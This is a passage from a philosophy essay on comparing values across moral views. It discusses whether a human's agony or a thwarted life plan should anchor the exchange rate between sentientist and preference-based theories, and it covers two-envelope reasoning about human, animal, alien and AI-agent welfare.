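Philosophers who ask what suffering is have split along similar lines. Brady's *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* discusses theories on which suffering is simply feeling bad. Brady himself defines it as an unpleasant feeling together with a desire, present at the same time, for the feeling to stop. Jennifer Corns, whom he argues against, defines suffering as "significant disruption to agency." These accounts are not about moral status, and a person could share Corns's concern for agency without calling every disruption suffering. But they suggest that a human in agony is in at least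 three bad conditions at once: feeling bad, wanting the feeling to stop when it doesn't, and being less able to act.

Brady's objection to feeling theories gives some support to k = 1. He thinks that if all suffering shared a distinctive feeling, we could find it by introspection, and we can't. Grief, shame and a headache feel nothing like each other. If their common feature is that the sufferer minds them, then a sentientist who measures suffering is measuring something close to the strength of a wish, which is what the preference theorist measures. The two views would then share the kind of content Tarsney requires.

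I doubt this helps the donor much. Brady's account still requires the unpleasant feeling, whereas on the donor's preference-based view the unmet wish is enough. If an unfelt wish matters as much as a felt wish of the same strength, the feeling adds nothing, and no sentientist would accept that.

### When the reasons come apart

All three reasons apply strongly to the woman, so the three views agree about her. They agree much less when only some of the reasons apply.

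In *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, Kious describes a patient he was treating for depression and alcohol dependence when the man's sister died in a car accident. The man worried that his antidepressants would stop him from grieving properly, but they didn't. A sentientist will think his grief is as bad as it feels, even if she also thinks it does him good later. On a preference-based view, how bad it is depends on which preference counts. At any given moment he may want the pain to ease, but he also wants to be someone who grieves for his sister. If only the second preference counts, his grief isn't bad for him at all. The same is true of the pain of a woman who refuses pain relief in childbirth because she wants to feel the birth.

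People who care about agency disagree about these cases. Brady argues that pain, remorse and grief often help us to function well. Pain keeps our attention on an injury and makes us protect it, and he notes that the surgeon Paul Brand had little success in building a painless warning system that did the same job. Remorse gets people to apologise more reliably than merely believing they did wrong. Corns replies that remorse does disrupt a person's agency, and should, because it is sometimes wrong to carry on undisturbed after wronging someone.

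A person's plans can also fail without the person feeling bad. Brady gives the example of colleagues who undermine his position as an academic manager behind his back. On Corns's account he suffers, although he feels nothing. Brady also considers an injury that ends his distance running at a time when he doesn't much care about running. An agency theorist might count that as a loss too, although it involves no bad feeling and frustrates no strong current wish.

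| Case | Does it feel bad? | Does it frustrate a preference? | Does it disrupt agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grief the mourner wants to feel | Yes | Partly, or not at all | Disputed |
| Manager undermined in secret | No | Yes | Yes |
| Injury to a runner who has lost interest | No | Barely | Yes |

Someone who wants a human anchor could reply that they chose agony because it is the one row in which every answer is yes. The views do agree that agony is bad, but the other rows show that what makes it bad differs between views. If we could remove the woman's wish for the pain to stop and leave the feeling unchanged, her condition would be no better on a strict sentientist view, but nothing bad would be left on a strict preference-based view. The two views' scores for agony could still be equal, but the fact that both are negative is no evidence that they are.

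### Agreeing that distress is bad and disputing how bad

People also disagree about how bad the same feeling is. Kious defines distress as negative emotions, such as fear and grief, in response to a threat to something one cares about, and he accepts that it is bad in itself. In one of his cases, Sigmund secretly uses an ultrasonic device to terrify Aaron from across the street. This is plainly wrong, even though Sigmund deceives nobody and does no other harm.

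But Kious thinks that almost any other human good outweighs distress. He imagines two men who arrive in an emergency room with identical heart attacks. Sigmund is terrified and Aaron, who has practised meditation for years, is calm. Kious thinks the doctor should flip a coin to decide whom to treat first. In another case, two soldiers have each injured a little toe, and the surgeon can save only one. Viktor has damaged five millimetres and will have mild anxiety for life if he loses the toe. Irvin has damaged ten millimetres and won't be anxious. Neither injury will affect how the men live, yet Kious thinks Irvin clearly has the stronger claim. He concludes that distress is mainly a sign that something else has gone wrong, and that it adds little or nothing to the badness of whatever caused it.

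His cases are less decisive than he suggests. Kious imagines Aaron complaining that, if passed over, he would lose an equal chance at a life-saving treatment because he happens to be less afraid. That is a complaint about fairness, and it could justify the coin toss even if Sigmund's fear were very bad. I also find it hard to believe that five millimetres of toe matter more than a lifetime of even mild anxiety. Since Kious is writing about emotional distress, he may think quite differently about the pain of a kidney stone.

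Still, he and a committed sentientist would both condemn the ultrasonic attack but disagree enormously about how much terror would be as bad as a broken leg. So a case they both condemn doesn't provide a unit for comparing their views.

### Mild pain and severe pain

Even if the donor chose a bodily pain and stipulated that it is bad on both her views, the exchange rate would depend on how severe the pain was, just as k earlier depended on whether she chose one hour of agony or ten. Suppose that a pain of intensity *s* has a badness of *s* on one view and *s*² on the other, perhaps because adherents of the second view think that the wish for a pain to stop grows faster than the pain does. On both views, every pain is bad, and the order of pains from least to worst is the same.

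| Intensity of the pain | Badness on the first view | Badness on the second view | Second-view units per first-view unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

If she treats the milder pain as equally bad on both views, one unit on the first view equals 2 units on the second, and if she treats the severe pain that way, it equals 10 units. In general, the exchange rate equals the pain's intensity, *s*, so each intensity gives a different rate.

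This can change what she should do. Suppose she is evenly split between the two views and can spare either one person a pain of 10 or nine people a pain of 2 each. Helping the one and helping the nine are worth 10 and 18 on the first view, and 100 and 36 on the second. If one unit on the first view equals 2 on the second, the averages in first-view units are 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 for the one and 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 18 = 18 for the nine, so she should help the one. If it equals 10, the averages are 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 for the one and 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 10.8 for the nine, so she should help the nine.

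She must choose which pain to use. She is most confident of the verdict about agony, but she may know mild pain much better. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024), an essay on comparing the welfare of humans, animals and artificial systems, St. Jules says he is unsure how the pains he has felt compare in intensity, and doubts that there is a precise fact about it. One reader commented that, while writing, he had no idea what intense pain feels like and had to rely on memory, which might understate it. If we use human suffering as the anchor because we know it from our own experience, that may be a reason to choose a mild pain, such as a stubbed toe, over agony.

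### Agony or a thwarted life plan

For many people, the failure of whatever they have organised their lives around would be the worst thing that could happen to them, worse even than agony. A novelist, for example, might lose the only manuscript of a book that took her twenty years to write.

Suppose that on the donor's sentientist view, losing the manuscript is 0.2 times as bad as an hour of agony, because that view counts only her disappointment. On the preference-based view, it is 5 times as bad, because she would go through five hours of agony to get the book back. The rest of the case is unchanged. The donor's credences are still 0.6 and 0.4, and the total loss for the 1,000 AI agents is still 10 times as bad as the hour of agony on the preference-based view.

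If she treats the agony as equally bad on both views, k = 1. If she instead treats the lost manuscript as equally bad on both, then 5k = 0.2, so k = 0.04.

| Anchor | k | Spare the person | Protect the agents' projects | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of agony | 1 | 1 | 4 | The agents |
| A thwarted life plan | 0.04 | 0.616 | 0.16 | The person |

Both anchors are things that happen to a human, and both are bad on all her views. She hasn't changed her credences or her views, but switching anchors sends the money to different recipients.

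Using agony as the anchor favours the preference-based view, even though agony is the sentientist's central example. On the preference-based view, an hour of agony is fairly minor compared with a ruined life plan, so if the agony is worth 1, the ruined plan is worth 5 and the other losses are scaled up too. In general, a view gains weight when the anchor is relatively unimportant on that view.

The choice between these two anchors matters only when the number of agents is between 250 and 3,850. With 1,000 agents, for example, the anchors give opposite answers. Below 250 both favour the person, and above 3,850 both favour the agents, so a donor facing a million AI agents wouldn't need to choose an anchor.

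Brady's undermined manager would be a worse anchor than the novelist. If a person never learns that her plan has failed and feels no effects of it, the loss counts for 0 on the sentientist view, and no positive value of k makes 5k equal to 0.

Riedener's norm of conservatism, which looked like the best argument for the agony anchor, now gives it less support. Under this norm, we should avoid assuming without explanation that we have badly misjudged familiar values. Suppose the donor has always been a sentientist and the preference-based view is true. She has then underestimated how bad thwarted plans are by a factor of 25 if she keeps agony fixed, or overestimated how bad agony is by the same factor if she keeps the plan fixed. Both are everyday values, and she has no obvious explanation for either mistake.

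The earlier crude measure of error, which added up her mistakes, gave k = 1 when the only other loss was an agent's cancelled project. With the human's plan included, her total error is |1 − k| + |0.2 − 5k| + 0.01k. This is smallest at k = 0.04, where it is about 0.96, compared with 4.81 at k = 1. If she instead measures her mistakes as ratios and divides them equally, she gets k = 0.2, which means she has overestimated agony and underestimated plans by a factor of 5 each. The agents would then win narrowly, by 0.8 to 0.68. I don't see how she could choose between these measures on the basis of conservatism alone.

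### Several human reference points

The donor might give each anchor an even chance of being right and average the two values of k, which gives (1 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.52. The agents' option would then score 2.08 and the person's about 0.81. But that calculation fixes the sentientist view's unit. She could just as well fix the preference-based view's unit, so that an hour of agony is worth 1 on that view and 1/k on the sentientist one. Since 1/k is either 1 or 25, its average is 13. The person's option now scores 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 1 = 8.2 and the agents' option scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the ranking reverses.

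This is a version of what St. Jules and others call the two envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other and a plausible calculation always seems to favour swapping. He gives a simple example that involves only human welfare. Suppose an unpleasant experience matters either twice as much or half as much as a certain preference, with a 50 per cent chance of each. If we hold the value of the experience fixed, the expected value of the preference is

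0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25

times as great. If we hold the preference fixed, the same sum shows that the experience is 1.25 times as important as the preference. Each comes out ahead of the other when the other is the unit.

Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the stakes. Suppose the experience and the preference are worth 1 and 2 on one possibility, and 2 and 1 on the other. Each then averages 1.5. Holding the experience fixed at 1 means halving both numbers on the second possibility, to 1 and 0.5. This keeps the ratio the same but halves that possibility's influence on the average. The choice of fixed point therefore decides how much is at stake under each possibility, which the 50 per cent credences do not determine.

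In the comments, another reader suggested using geometric means to compare species. The geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1 whichever way the comparison runs. For the donor, the geometric mean of 1 and 0.04 is 0.2, the same figure she got by dividing her mistakes equally. St. Jules rejected the method as unprincipled because it doesn't maximise expected value. The donor could still accept it as a compromise, but she would need a reason other than its symmetry.

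St. Jules proposes doing the calculation separately for each reference point. The donor would hold the value of the agony fixed and work out the expected value of every option relative to it, then do the same for the thwarted plan, a mild pain, and any other human case she takes seriously. If she knows how some of these reference points compare, she can combine them in a weighted sum. For the rest, St. Jules recommends a method that doesn't require comparing their value. His examples include a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates for each view negotiate over what to do, and approaches based on bargaining, equalising variance, or property rights. He leans towards dividing resources among the outlooks, perhaps in proportion to one's credence in each.

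If the donor trusted the two anchors equally, she could give half the money to the person and half to the agents. If she couldn't split it, she might equalise the variance of the two rows of scores in the table above, counting "spend nothing" as 0 in each. The agents would then average 1.48 and the person 1.47. If she gave the agony anchor 49 per cent of the weight instead of 50, the person would score higher. I wouldn't put much trust in an answer that depends on a single percentage point.

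This proposal loses much of the expected benefit of a human anchor. St. Jules originally argues for holding the value of human welfare fixed, but he concludes that at most one of these human reference points can be fixed at a time, and that any argument for choosing one over the others is likely to be weak. In the comments, he also agrees that observing how bad a stubbed toe is, if hedonism is true, may give little or no evidence about its absolute value on a non-hedonistic theory. It can still give evidence about *relative* value. If a stubbed toe turns out milder than expected compared with a paper cut, that is usually a reason to think it matters less than expected on the other theories too.

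He thinks the anchor works well for narrower doubts. Two hedonists might disagree about whether the intensity of pain depends on how many neurons are firing. Both are trying to explain the same felt pain, so they can hold its badness fixed while they argue about what produces it. The donor, however, doubts whether the felt pain is what matters.

The calculations for separate reference points may all favour the same option, in which case the donor doesn't have to combine them. St. Jules thinks something like this is plausible for chickens. Suppose any moral reason that applies to a human is at least half as likely to apply in a similar form to a chicken, with at least a hundredth of the strength. The chicken's expected weight is then at least 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of a human's, whichever human reference point one uses. The donor can't argue this way about the AI agents, because she is certain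 that they feel nothing. The reasons based on feeling that apply to the person therefore have no chance of applying to the agents.

### Kammerer's coincidence

Even if agony were the only candidate for an anchor, it wouldn't be equally bad on both views, according to an argument that St. Jules attributes to the philosopher François Kammerer. Kammerer was writing about the dispute between realists and illusionists about phenomenal consciousness. Realists think that experiences have private, felt qualities that we discover by introspection. Illusionists think that people do have experiences, but that introspection misleads them into believing in these qualities.

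Suppose that phenomenal pain, if it existed, would be bad because of how it feels. If illusionists are right, no pain has this phenomenal quality. Pain might still be bad, but it would have to be bad for some other reason, such as the sufferer's wish for it to stop. Kammerer argues that it would be an amazing coincidence if this other reason made pain exactly as bad as the phenomenal quality would have.

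The donor's views similarly trace the badness of agony to different sources. Setting k = 1 assumes that the two sources provide the same amount of badness for whichever pain she has chosen as her anchor. The example of *s* and *s*² shows that they could easily match for one pain and differ for another.

I think the argument succeeds against the claim that k is exactly 1, but it gives her no reason to favor a larger or a smaller value. With 1,000 agents and her original credences, she only needs to know whether k is above 1/6. Even if k is unlikely to be exactly 1, it could be 0.8 or 3, and she would help the agents in either case. But she can no longer treat 1 as the default value that others have to argue against.

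Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* argues, more radically, that if materialism about the mind is true, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially significant morally. If the donor accepted this, she would mainly have a reason to lower her credence in the sentientist view. She couldn't use it to work out how bad agony is if that view is true.

St. Jules replies that a person who moves from realism to illusionism can keep her judgment of how bad pain is and accept that she was wrong about why. He draws on the philosopher Keith Frankish's idea of "zero qualia," the properties of our experiences that lead us to *judge* that they have private, felt qualities. Both sides can agree that experiences have these properties and disagree only about whether the properties are phenomenal. If these properties make pain bad, they do so whichever side is right, and the two sides don't need a coincidence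 to agree on how bad it is.

St. Jules acknowledges that his reply has a weakness. A realist may value phenomenal qualities because they are phenomenal and regard our judgments about them as mere effects. An illusionist may instead value the judgments themselves, or the brain processes behind them. Each would then accuse the other of valuing the wrong thing, and they would have no common ground for a comparison. St. Jules says he is much less convinced of his method here than when two theories explain the same pain. He thinks that people should value consciousness "whatever it is", and not phenomenal consciousness in particular. Someone who did that could use his reply.

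The donor could make the same move by starting from her conviction that agony is terrible, whatever the reason, and treating sentientism and the preference-based view as two explanations of it. I think this is the most promising defence of k = 1, and it doesn't make agony equally bad on both views by definition. But she is presumably also convinced that losing twenty years' work is terrible, and she could start from that conviction instead. The two views differ by a factor of 25 on how bad the lost work is relative to the agony, so she can't hold the badness of both fixed across the views.

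## Why anchor on humans rather than on other minds?

So far, the donor has considered only human experiences as anchors. She could instead base her unit on the badness of one AI agent's cancelled project, or on the pain of some other animal. The calculations would seem just as reasonable, and they could easily lead to the opposite conclusion. Following a suggestion from Carl Shulman, Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of animals and other possible minds, compared this difficulty to the two envelopes puzzle. The donor met a version of that puzzle when she averaged her two human anchors.

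### One human and two elephants

In the original puzzle, a player picks one of two envelopes at random and may swap it, unopened, for the other. If hers contains x, the other is equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, an average of 1.25x, so it seems she should swap. By the same argument, she should then swap back.

Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, traces one version of the error to the unit of measurement. Suppose the player knows that the envelopes contain $50 and $100, but not which is which. Each contains $75 on average, so she has no reason to swap. In the argument for swapping, x means $50 if the money doubles and $100 if it halves, so gaining x and losing half of x both amount to $50.

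In Tomasik's version, one human and two elephants are about to suffer the same temporary pain, and someone can press a button that spares the human or a button that spares both elephants. She gives even odds to two views. On one, every individual counts equally. On the other, individuals count in proportion to how many neurons they have, and an elephant has a quarter as many as a human. (The quarter comes from an outdated estimate that Tomasik keeps for convenience. Elephants actually have about three times as many neurons as humans, nearly all of them in the cerebellum.)

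| What she holds fixed | Option | Individuals count equally | Neurons count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human's pain = 1 | Spare the human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Spare the elephants | 2 | 0.5 | **1.25** |
| The elephants' pain = 1 | Spare the human | 0.5 | 2 | **1.25** |
| | Spare the elephants | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If she measures in human pain, sparing the elephants looks 5/4 as good as sparing the human, but if she measures in elephant pain, sparing the human looks 5/4 as good as sparing the elephants.

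Measuring in dollars resolves the envelope paradox, and Tomasik thinks the elephant case has a similar solution if the person's doubts are purely factual. Suppose she measures pleasure by how fast neurons fire in certain parts of the brain. She knows from studying humans that one happy human scores 1, but she thinks two happy elephants are equally likely to score 0.5 or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, and no paradox arises because she uses a single measure and is unsure only of the elephants' score on it.

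Tomasik thinks there is no solution for someone who is unsure which measure to use. Each measure's unit is arbitrary, so she can make either one dominate the average by changing the units. He warns that the elephant case is misleading because two utilitarian views that differ only in a number look as though they share a scale, whereas nobody expects to average a utilitarian's scores with those of someone who thinks lying is forbidden. He would rather use a moral parliament.

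### Karnofsky's two methods

This choice can affect how a lot of money is spent. In 2018 Holden Karnofsky discussed it in a post for Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how to divide its grants between helping people, helping farm animals and protecting the long-term future. He contrasted a human-centric view, on which chickens have no moral weight, with an animal-inclusive view, on which a chicken counts at least 1 per cent as much as a human.

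Method A holds the value of improving a human life fixed. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a chicken counts for 1 per cent as much as a human and a 50 per cent chance that it counts for nothing, its expected weight is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.005. On this method, a grant that helps 300,000 chickens is better than one that helps 1,000 people, but a grant that helps 100,000 is worse.

Method B treats the value of improving a chicken's life as the same on both views. A human life is then worth up to 100 chicken lives on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric one. Even modest credence in the human-centric view therefore leads to almost the same choices as certainty would.

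In a hypothetical comparison in Karnofsky's post, a dollar spent on getting hens out of cages improves 1,000 chicken-years, while improving one human-year by the same amount takes $500. If a chicken counts for 0.005 of a human, a dollar spent on hens is worth 5 human-years and a dollar spent on people is worth 0.002, so the work on hens is 2,500 times as cost-effective. Method B gives a finite answer only if the human-centric view gives a chicken some weight, so this example uses a billionth of a human's weight instead of zero. The expected value of a human-year is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,000,000,000, or about 500 million chicken-years. A dollar spent on people is now worth about a million chicken-years and a dollar spent on hens is worth 1,000, so the work on people is 1,000 times as cost-effective, although the probabilities are the same.

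Karnofsky found method A more intuitive because it implies that more value is at stake in the world if animals count. But he saw no clear principle for choosing between the methods. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into separate budgets for different worldviews.

### Why the two averages disagree

Let X be the weight of a chicken divided by the weight of a human. Method A calculates the expected value of X, and method B calculates the expected value of 1/X. One might expect the second number to be the inverse of the first, but for any positive X that isn't certain,

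E(1/X) > 1/E(X).

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The graph of 1/x curves upward, so the average of two points on the curve lies above the curve. In the elephant case, X is 2 or 0.5, and its expected value is 1.25. The inverse of 1.25 is 0.8, but the expected value of 1/X is 1.25. For the chickens, the expected value of X is 0.005, whose inverse is 200, whereas method B gives 500 million.

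The calculation that matters for the decision compares the expected value of helping a chicken, E(C), with the expected value of helping a human, E(H). A reader's comment on *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, the essay by St. Jules, shows how this is related to the ratios that people usually estimate. If p₁ and p₂ are the credences in two theories, and H and C are the weights of a human and a chicken on each, then

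E(C)/E(H) = [p₁H₁ × (C₁/H₁) + p₂H₂ × (C₂/H₂)] / (p₁H₁ + p₂H₂).

The formula averages the ratios C₁/H₁ and C₂/H₂, weighting each by the credence in its theory multiplied by how much a human matters on that theory. If a human matters equally on both theories, H₁ and H₂ cancel and the formula becomes method A. If a chicken matters equally on both, the formula gives the inverse of method B's answer. So the two methods differ in what they assume stays the same whichever theory is true.

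Ackermans proves that comparing expected ratios gives the right answer if the unit has the same finite, non-zero expected value on every hypothesis. The proof assumes that each hypothesis fixes the options' values relative to the unit. In the envelope puzzle, the amount in the player's own envelope does not meet the condition on expected value. The combined amount in both envelopes does, because its expected value is the same whether she picked the larger or the smaller envelope. Each envelope's expected share of that total is one half.

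In the elephant case, one could also measure harm against the combined pain of the human and the two elephants. Sparing the elephants then prevents two thirds of the harm on one view and one third on the other, so on average the human and the elephants tie at one half each. This is the equal-range rule again. It is correct only if the combined pain is equally bad on both views, but if a human's pain is fixed at 1, the combined pain is 3 on one view and 1.5 on the other. The arithmetic alone gives no reason to hold the human's pain fixed rather than the elephants' pain or the total.

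There are reasons to prefer anchoring on humans (method A) to anchoring on chickens (method B), though they are not decisive. Method B implies that a human matters ten million times as much if chickens are nearly worthless as she does if a chicken counts for 1 per cent as much as a human. Someone who grew more doubtful about chickens would have to raise her estimate of the value of human life enormously, though she had learned nothing about humans.

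The other reason to anchor on humans is that the human-centric view gives chickens zero weight, not a billionth of a human's, and a human's weight can't be divided by zero. St. Jules points out that anyone who thinks chickens might not matter at all isn't holding their weight fixed by setting it to 1. If she treats the result of the division as infinite, humans get an infinite expected weight and every finite comparison becomes useless. If she replaces the zero with an infinitesimal, she rules out the possibility she was allowing for, that chickens don't matter at all.

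The donor would have this problem if she took the cancellation of one AI agent's project as her unit. The cancellation has no weight on the sentientist view, to which she gives a credence of 0.6, so a person's agony would be infinitely important in expectation, and no number of cancelled projects could outweigh it.

This objection rules out many anchors, but it doesn't single out humans. Someone who is certain that dogs matter could divide by a dog's pain without trouble. St. Jules also concedes that a human's weight could in principle be zero. Defending the human anchor requires a reason to think that the value of human suffering in particular stays the same across the hypotheses.

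### What people know from their own pain

St. Jules finds that reason in how people come to care about suffering. A headache seems bad directly to the person who has it, without her needing a theory of what headaches are. If she learned that humans have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, or that a different chemical in the brain produces pleasure, she wouldn't conclude that her headaches had mattered less than she thought. St. Jules credits Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver with the idea of treating the problem this way, as doubt about facts relative to what we experience.

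He illustrates it with a story told by Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated for Open Philanthropy which beings have moral status. Muehlhauser imagines spraining his ankle while playing soccer and not noticing for five seconds. Then the pain floods in, and he hopes that nothing like *this*, whatever it is, happens to fish. If fish have only what was going on in him during the first five seconds, he isn't sure he cares. He knows what he is asking about fish even though he has no theory of pain.

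Suppose, similarly, that someone values water in itself and has measured all the liquid water in the world, but doesn't know whether ice is water too. When she finds out that it is, she learns that the world contains more of what she values, and the liquid water is worth the same as before. It would be strange for her to hold the value of ice fixed and conclude that liquid water is worth less than she thought, because she valued ice only insofar as it might be water. St. Jules thinks the same reasoning applies to other animals. We understand a chicken's suffering as something like ours, to whatever degree it is, so learning that chickens suffer should raise our estimate of how much suffering there is without changing how bad we think our own is.

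Theories of consciousness can share a unit for the same reason. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system combines information, and global workspace theory ties it to information that becomes available throughout the brain. The two theories share no foundation from which to build an exchange rate. But both are attempts to explain the same human experiences, and the value lies in those experiences. If neuron counts are relevant because they might explain how intensely an animal feels, the person with the two buttons should therefore hold the human's pain fixed, which favors the elephants by 1.25 to 1.

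One reader objected that feeling a particular amount of pain can't show that the amount is the same on two theories of welfare, as this argument needs it to. He imagined an unfeeling robot that interviews people and works out that breaking an arm is ten times as bad as stubbing a toe. The robot wouldn't be surprised if God then told it that a stubbed toe is worth −1 on some absolute scale, or −0.001. The reader thinks that theories of welfare, like the robot's findings, predict how pains compare but are consistent with any absolute amount.

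He also thinks we sometimes have reason to expect a difference. Suppose two theories agree about how much the simplest brain that can feel does feel, but on the first, feeling grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and on the second, it grows with the square of that number. If a human has 1,000 times as many neurons as the simplest creature (an invented figure), a human feels 1,000 times as much as the creature on the first theory and 1,000,000 times as much on the second. If we give the theories equal credence, the creature is worth 1/500,500 of a human when we hold the creature's feeling fixed across the theories, and about 1/2,000 when we hold the human's fixed. The creature therefore matters about 250 times as much on the human anchor.

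St. Jules would still hold human welfare fixed here, as he would for any two hedonists who disagree only about what produces felt pain. His reply is convincing in this example, since nobody has felt what the simplest creature feels, and the two theories' agreement about it is only assumed. But a good argument that feeling begins at the same level on both theories would give the human anchor a serious rival.

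The debate about small animals has a related gap. *Might Intense Agony Be Widespread?* (2026) argues that shrimp, insects and fish may well feel intense pain, partly because we understand consciousness too poorly to be confident of very low estimates, just as we shouldn't be confident that an unknown alien species is tiny. The essay acknowledges that two-envelope questions complicate this argument, but it refers readers to St. Jules and leaves the subject to a later post.

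A commenter on the essay points out that multiplying every reward and punishment in an animal's brain by the same number would leave its choices unchanged, so behaviour can't reveal how intense its experiences are. The commenter takes seriously two possibilities: that a shrimp's experiences are as intense as a human's, and that intensity grows with the square of the number of neurons. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, so on the second view its experiences are a trillionth as intense. Suppose the two views are equally likely. If we hold the value of human pain fixed, a shrimp's pain is worth half as much on average, but if we hold the value of shrimp pain fixed, a human's pain is worth 500 billion times as much on average, so almost the whole case for concern about such animals depends on the choice of anchor.

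### Aliens with the same argument

If humans may use their own suffering as the unit, so may any other beings that suffer. St. Jules imagines intelligent aliens with a state called a-suffering, which resembles human suffering but may differ from it in ways that neither side understands. Suppose everyone agrees that a-suffering is equally likely to be twice as bad or half as bad as human suffering. Humans who set their own suffering at 1 give a-suffering an expected badness of 1.25, and aliens who set a-suffering at 1 give human suffering the same expected badness. Each species therefore concludes that the other should get priority, even though both are impartial and agree on all the probabilities.

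He doesn't find this objectionable. Humans know what human suffering is like and the aliens don't, so they have different evidence, which often leads to different conclusions. They may also value slightly different things, as a hedonist and a preference utilitarian do. If humans and aliens were more modest about their own moral standpoints, each could give some weight to the other's, and their priorities would move closer together.

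Chickens don't raise this difficulty because, as far as anyone knows, no chicken has a view about how much humans matter impartially. If chickens did have views, they would probably care very little about us. So method B doesn't express the chickens' side of the argument. One could imagine the standpoint of an impartial thinker who suffers as a chicken does, but St. Jules calls this speculative and has reservations about it. An AI system that could both suffer and reason about ethics would be more like the aliens.

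### Choosing before knowing one's species

A commenter on St. Jules's essay extended the alien case to someone who doesn't yet know whether she is a human or an alien and has no memory of suffering. The situation is symmetrical, so she has no reason to favour either species. Then she learns which she is and remembers her own pain. If she is human, she will pay to help aliens instead of humans, and if she is an alien, she will pay to help humans instead. She can predict that she will pay to switch whatever she learns, which seems to be a mistake.

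In the commenter's second example, which doesn't involve aliens, two people agree that there is an even chance that bed nets are twice as good as deworming and an even chance of the reverse. One studies bed nets and the other studies deworming, and each becomes 10 per cent more effective at the work he studied. The first now has a good idea of how much good bed nets do, so he fixes their value at 1. Deworming then has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 1.1 for bed nets with his training, so he switches to deworming. The second does the opposite. Both kinds of work still get done, but each person does the one he knows less about, and the benefit of their training is lost. Beforehand, both would have wanted to promise not to switch.

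St. Jules replied that the humans and aliens could trade, each agreeing to look after its own kind, as the two workers could. That doesn't help when the parties can't communicate. He was reluctant to bind his future self to a choice that would look wrong later, but he saw the appeal of the promise. A person who has studied bed nets knows that the evidence about deworming would have made him want to stay where he was, and it seems odd to ignore that evidence just because he hasn't seen the details.

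The standard remedy for the envelope puzzle is to consider what one expected before looking. A player who finds $100 should ask how likely the other envelope was to contain $50, and how likely $200. For some amounts, she should keep her envelope rather than switch. The commenter suggested treating suffering the same way, by asking how bad we should have expected it to be before we felt any.

If humans and aliens share the same prior expectations, they can't both be right to give the other's suffering more weight. Suppose that however bad human suffering turns out to be, alien suffering is 1.25 times as bad on average. Then before anyone has felt anything, the expected badness of alien suffering is 1.25 times that of human suffering. If the same holds in the other direction, the expected badness of human suffering is 1.25 times that of alien suffering. These can't both be true if the two expected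 values are finite and positive.

St. Jules can avoid this contradiction because he doubts that a single scale with a single set of priors exists. Someone who had never suffered would have to fix such a scale arbitrarily, and our own experience narrows the choice to scales based on it. He also considers a person who remembers a stubbed toe but doesn't know which species she belongs to. She can set a human's stubbed toe, as valued by a human, equal to an alien's, as valued by an alien. If she thinks she is equally likely to be human or alien, each stubbed toe has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.125, and she has no reason to pay for a switch until she learns her species.

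His answer is a problem for anyone who accepts a universal scale of value. On such a scale there is a fact about how human and alien suffering compare, and a person's expectations about that fact should take both kinds of being into account. She can't justify the 1.25 just by starting from the pain she happens to know. Direct acquaintance supports the human anchor best on a view like Riedener's, where comparisons depend on a person's own reasonable deliberation rather than on facts that hold for everybody.

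### Other people's pain and hidden minds

The same commenter noticed that each person has felt only her own pain, not human pain in general. People may well differ in how intensely they feel things, and no one knows whether she is above or below average. If a stranger's stubbed toe is equally likely to hurt half as much as her own or twice as much, its expected badness is 1.25 times that of her own. If perfect altruists all reasoned this way, each would give her painkillers to someone else, even if a tenth of the pills got lost on the way.

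St. Jules largely agrees, and says that extending the anchor from one's own experience to other people's assumes that humans are alike. The assumption is a good one, since humans have similar nervous systems and can describe their pains to one another. But it means that the anchor depends on similarity as well as firsthand experience. Some other animals also resemble humans, so a person who relies on similarity to judge a stranger's suffering has some reason, though a weaker one, to rely on it for an ape's or an elephant's.

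Parts of a person's brain may also be conscious and suffer without her being able to report it. If so, her sense of how bad a burn is leaves out what those parts feel. St. Jules answers that she should hold fixed only the suffering she has access to, and count any hidden subjects as additional beings. For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that every human brain contains 99 hidden subjects, each of which suffers as much as the person does, and that chicken brains contain none. A human's expected weight is then 1 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.9. If a chicken's weight is 0.005 when measured against the suffering the person has access to, its weight relative to the whole human is 0.005 / 10.9, or about 0.0005. The unit is unchanged, but the chicken's weight relative to a human has fallen by about nine tenths.

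The number of hidden subjects could be far larger. A brain missing one neuron would presumably still be conscious, and so would the same brain missing a different neuron instead. If all these overlapping systems are counted separately, the number of subjects might grow exponentially with the size of the brain. Even a small credence in this way of counting would then give a single whale more expected weight than all living humans. St. Jules thinks that is absurd. He considers it a moral question whether to count overlapping systems separately, and he is unwilling to let a tiny credence in the most extreme answer determine the result.

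He gives a similar reply to readers who worry that the human anchor gives too much weight to small chances that insects, single cells or artificial minds matter. He says they should blame expected value maximisation instead, and give more credence to moral views that are cautious about acting on small probabilities. To be consistent, though, someone who refuses to help chickens because there is only a 1 per cent chance that they matter as much as humans should also refuse to fund a project for humans that has a 1 per cent chance of working.

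### Rethink Priorities' animal weights

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has published estimates of how much various farmed animals matter relative to humans. Shiller concluded later in 2024 that these estimates largely avoid the error Tomasik described, although they average over several theories about how behaviour and brains indicate the intensity of feeling.

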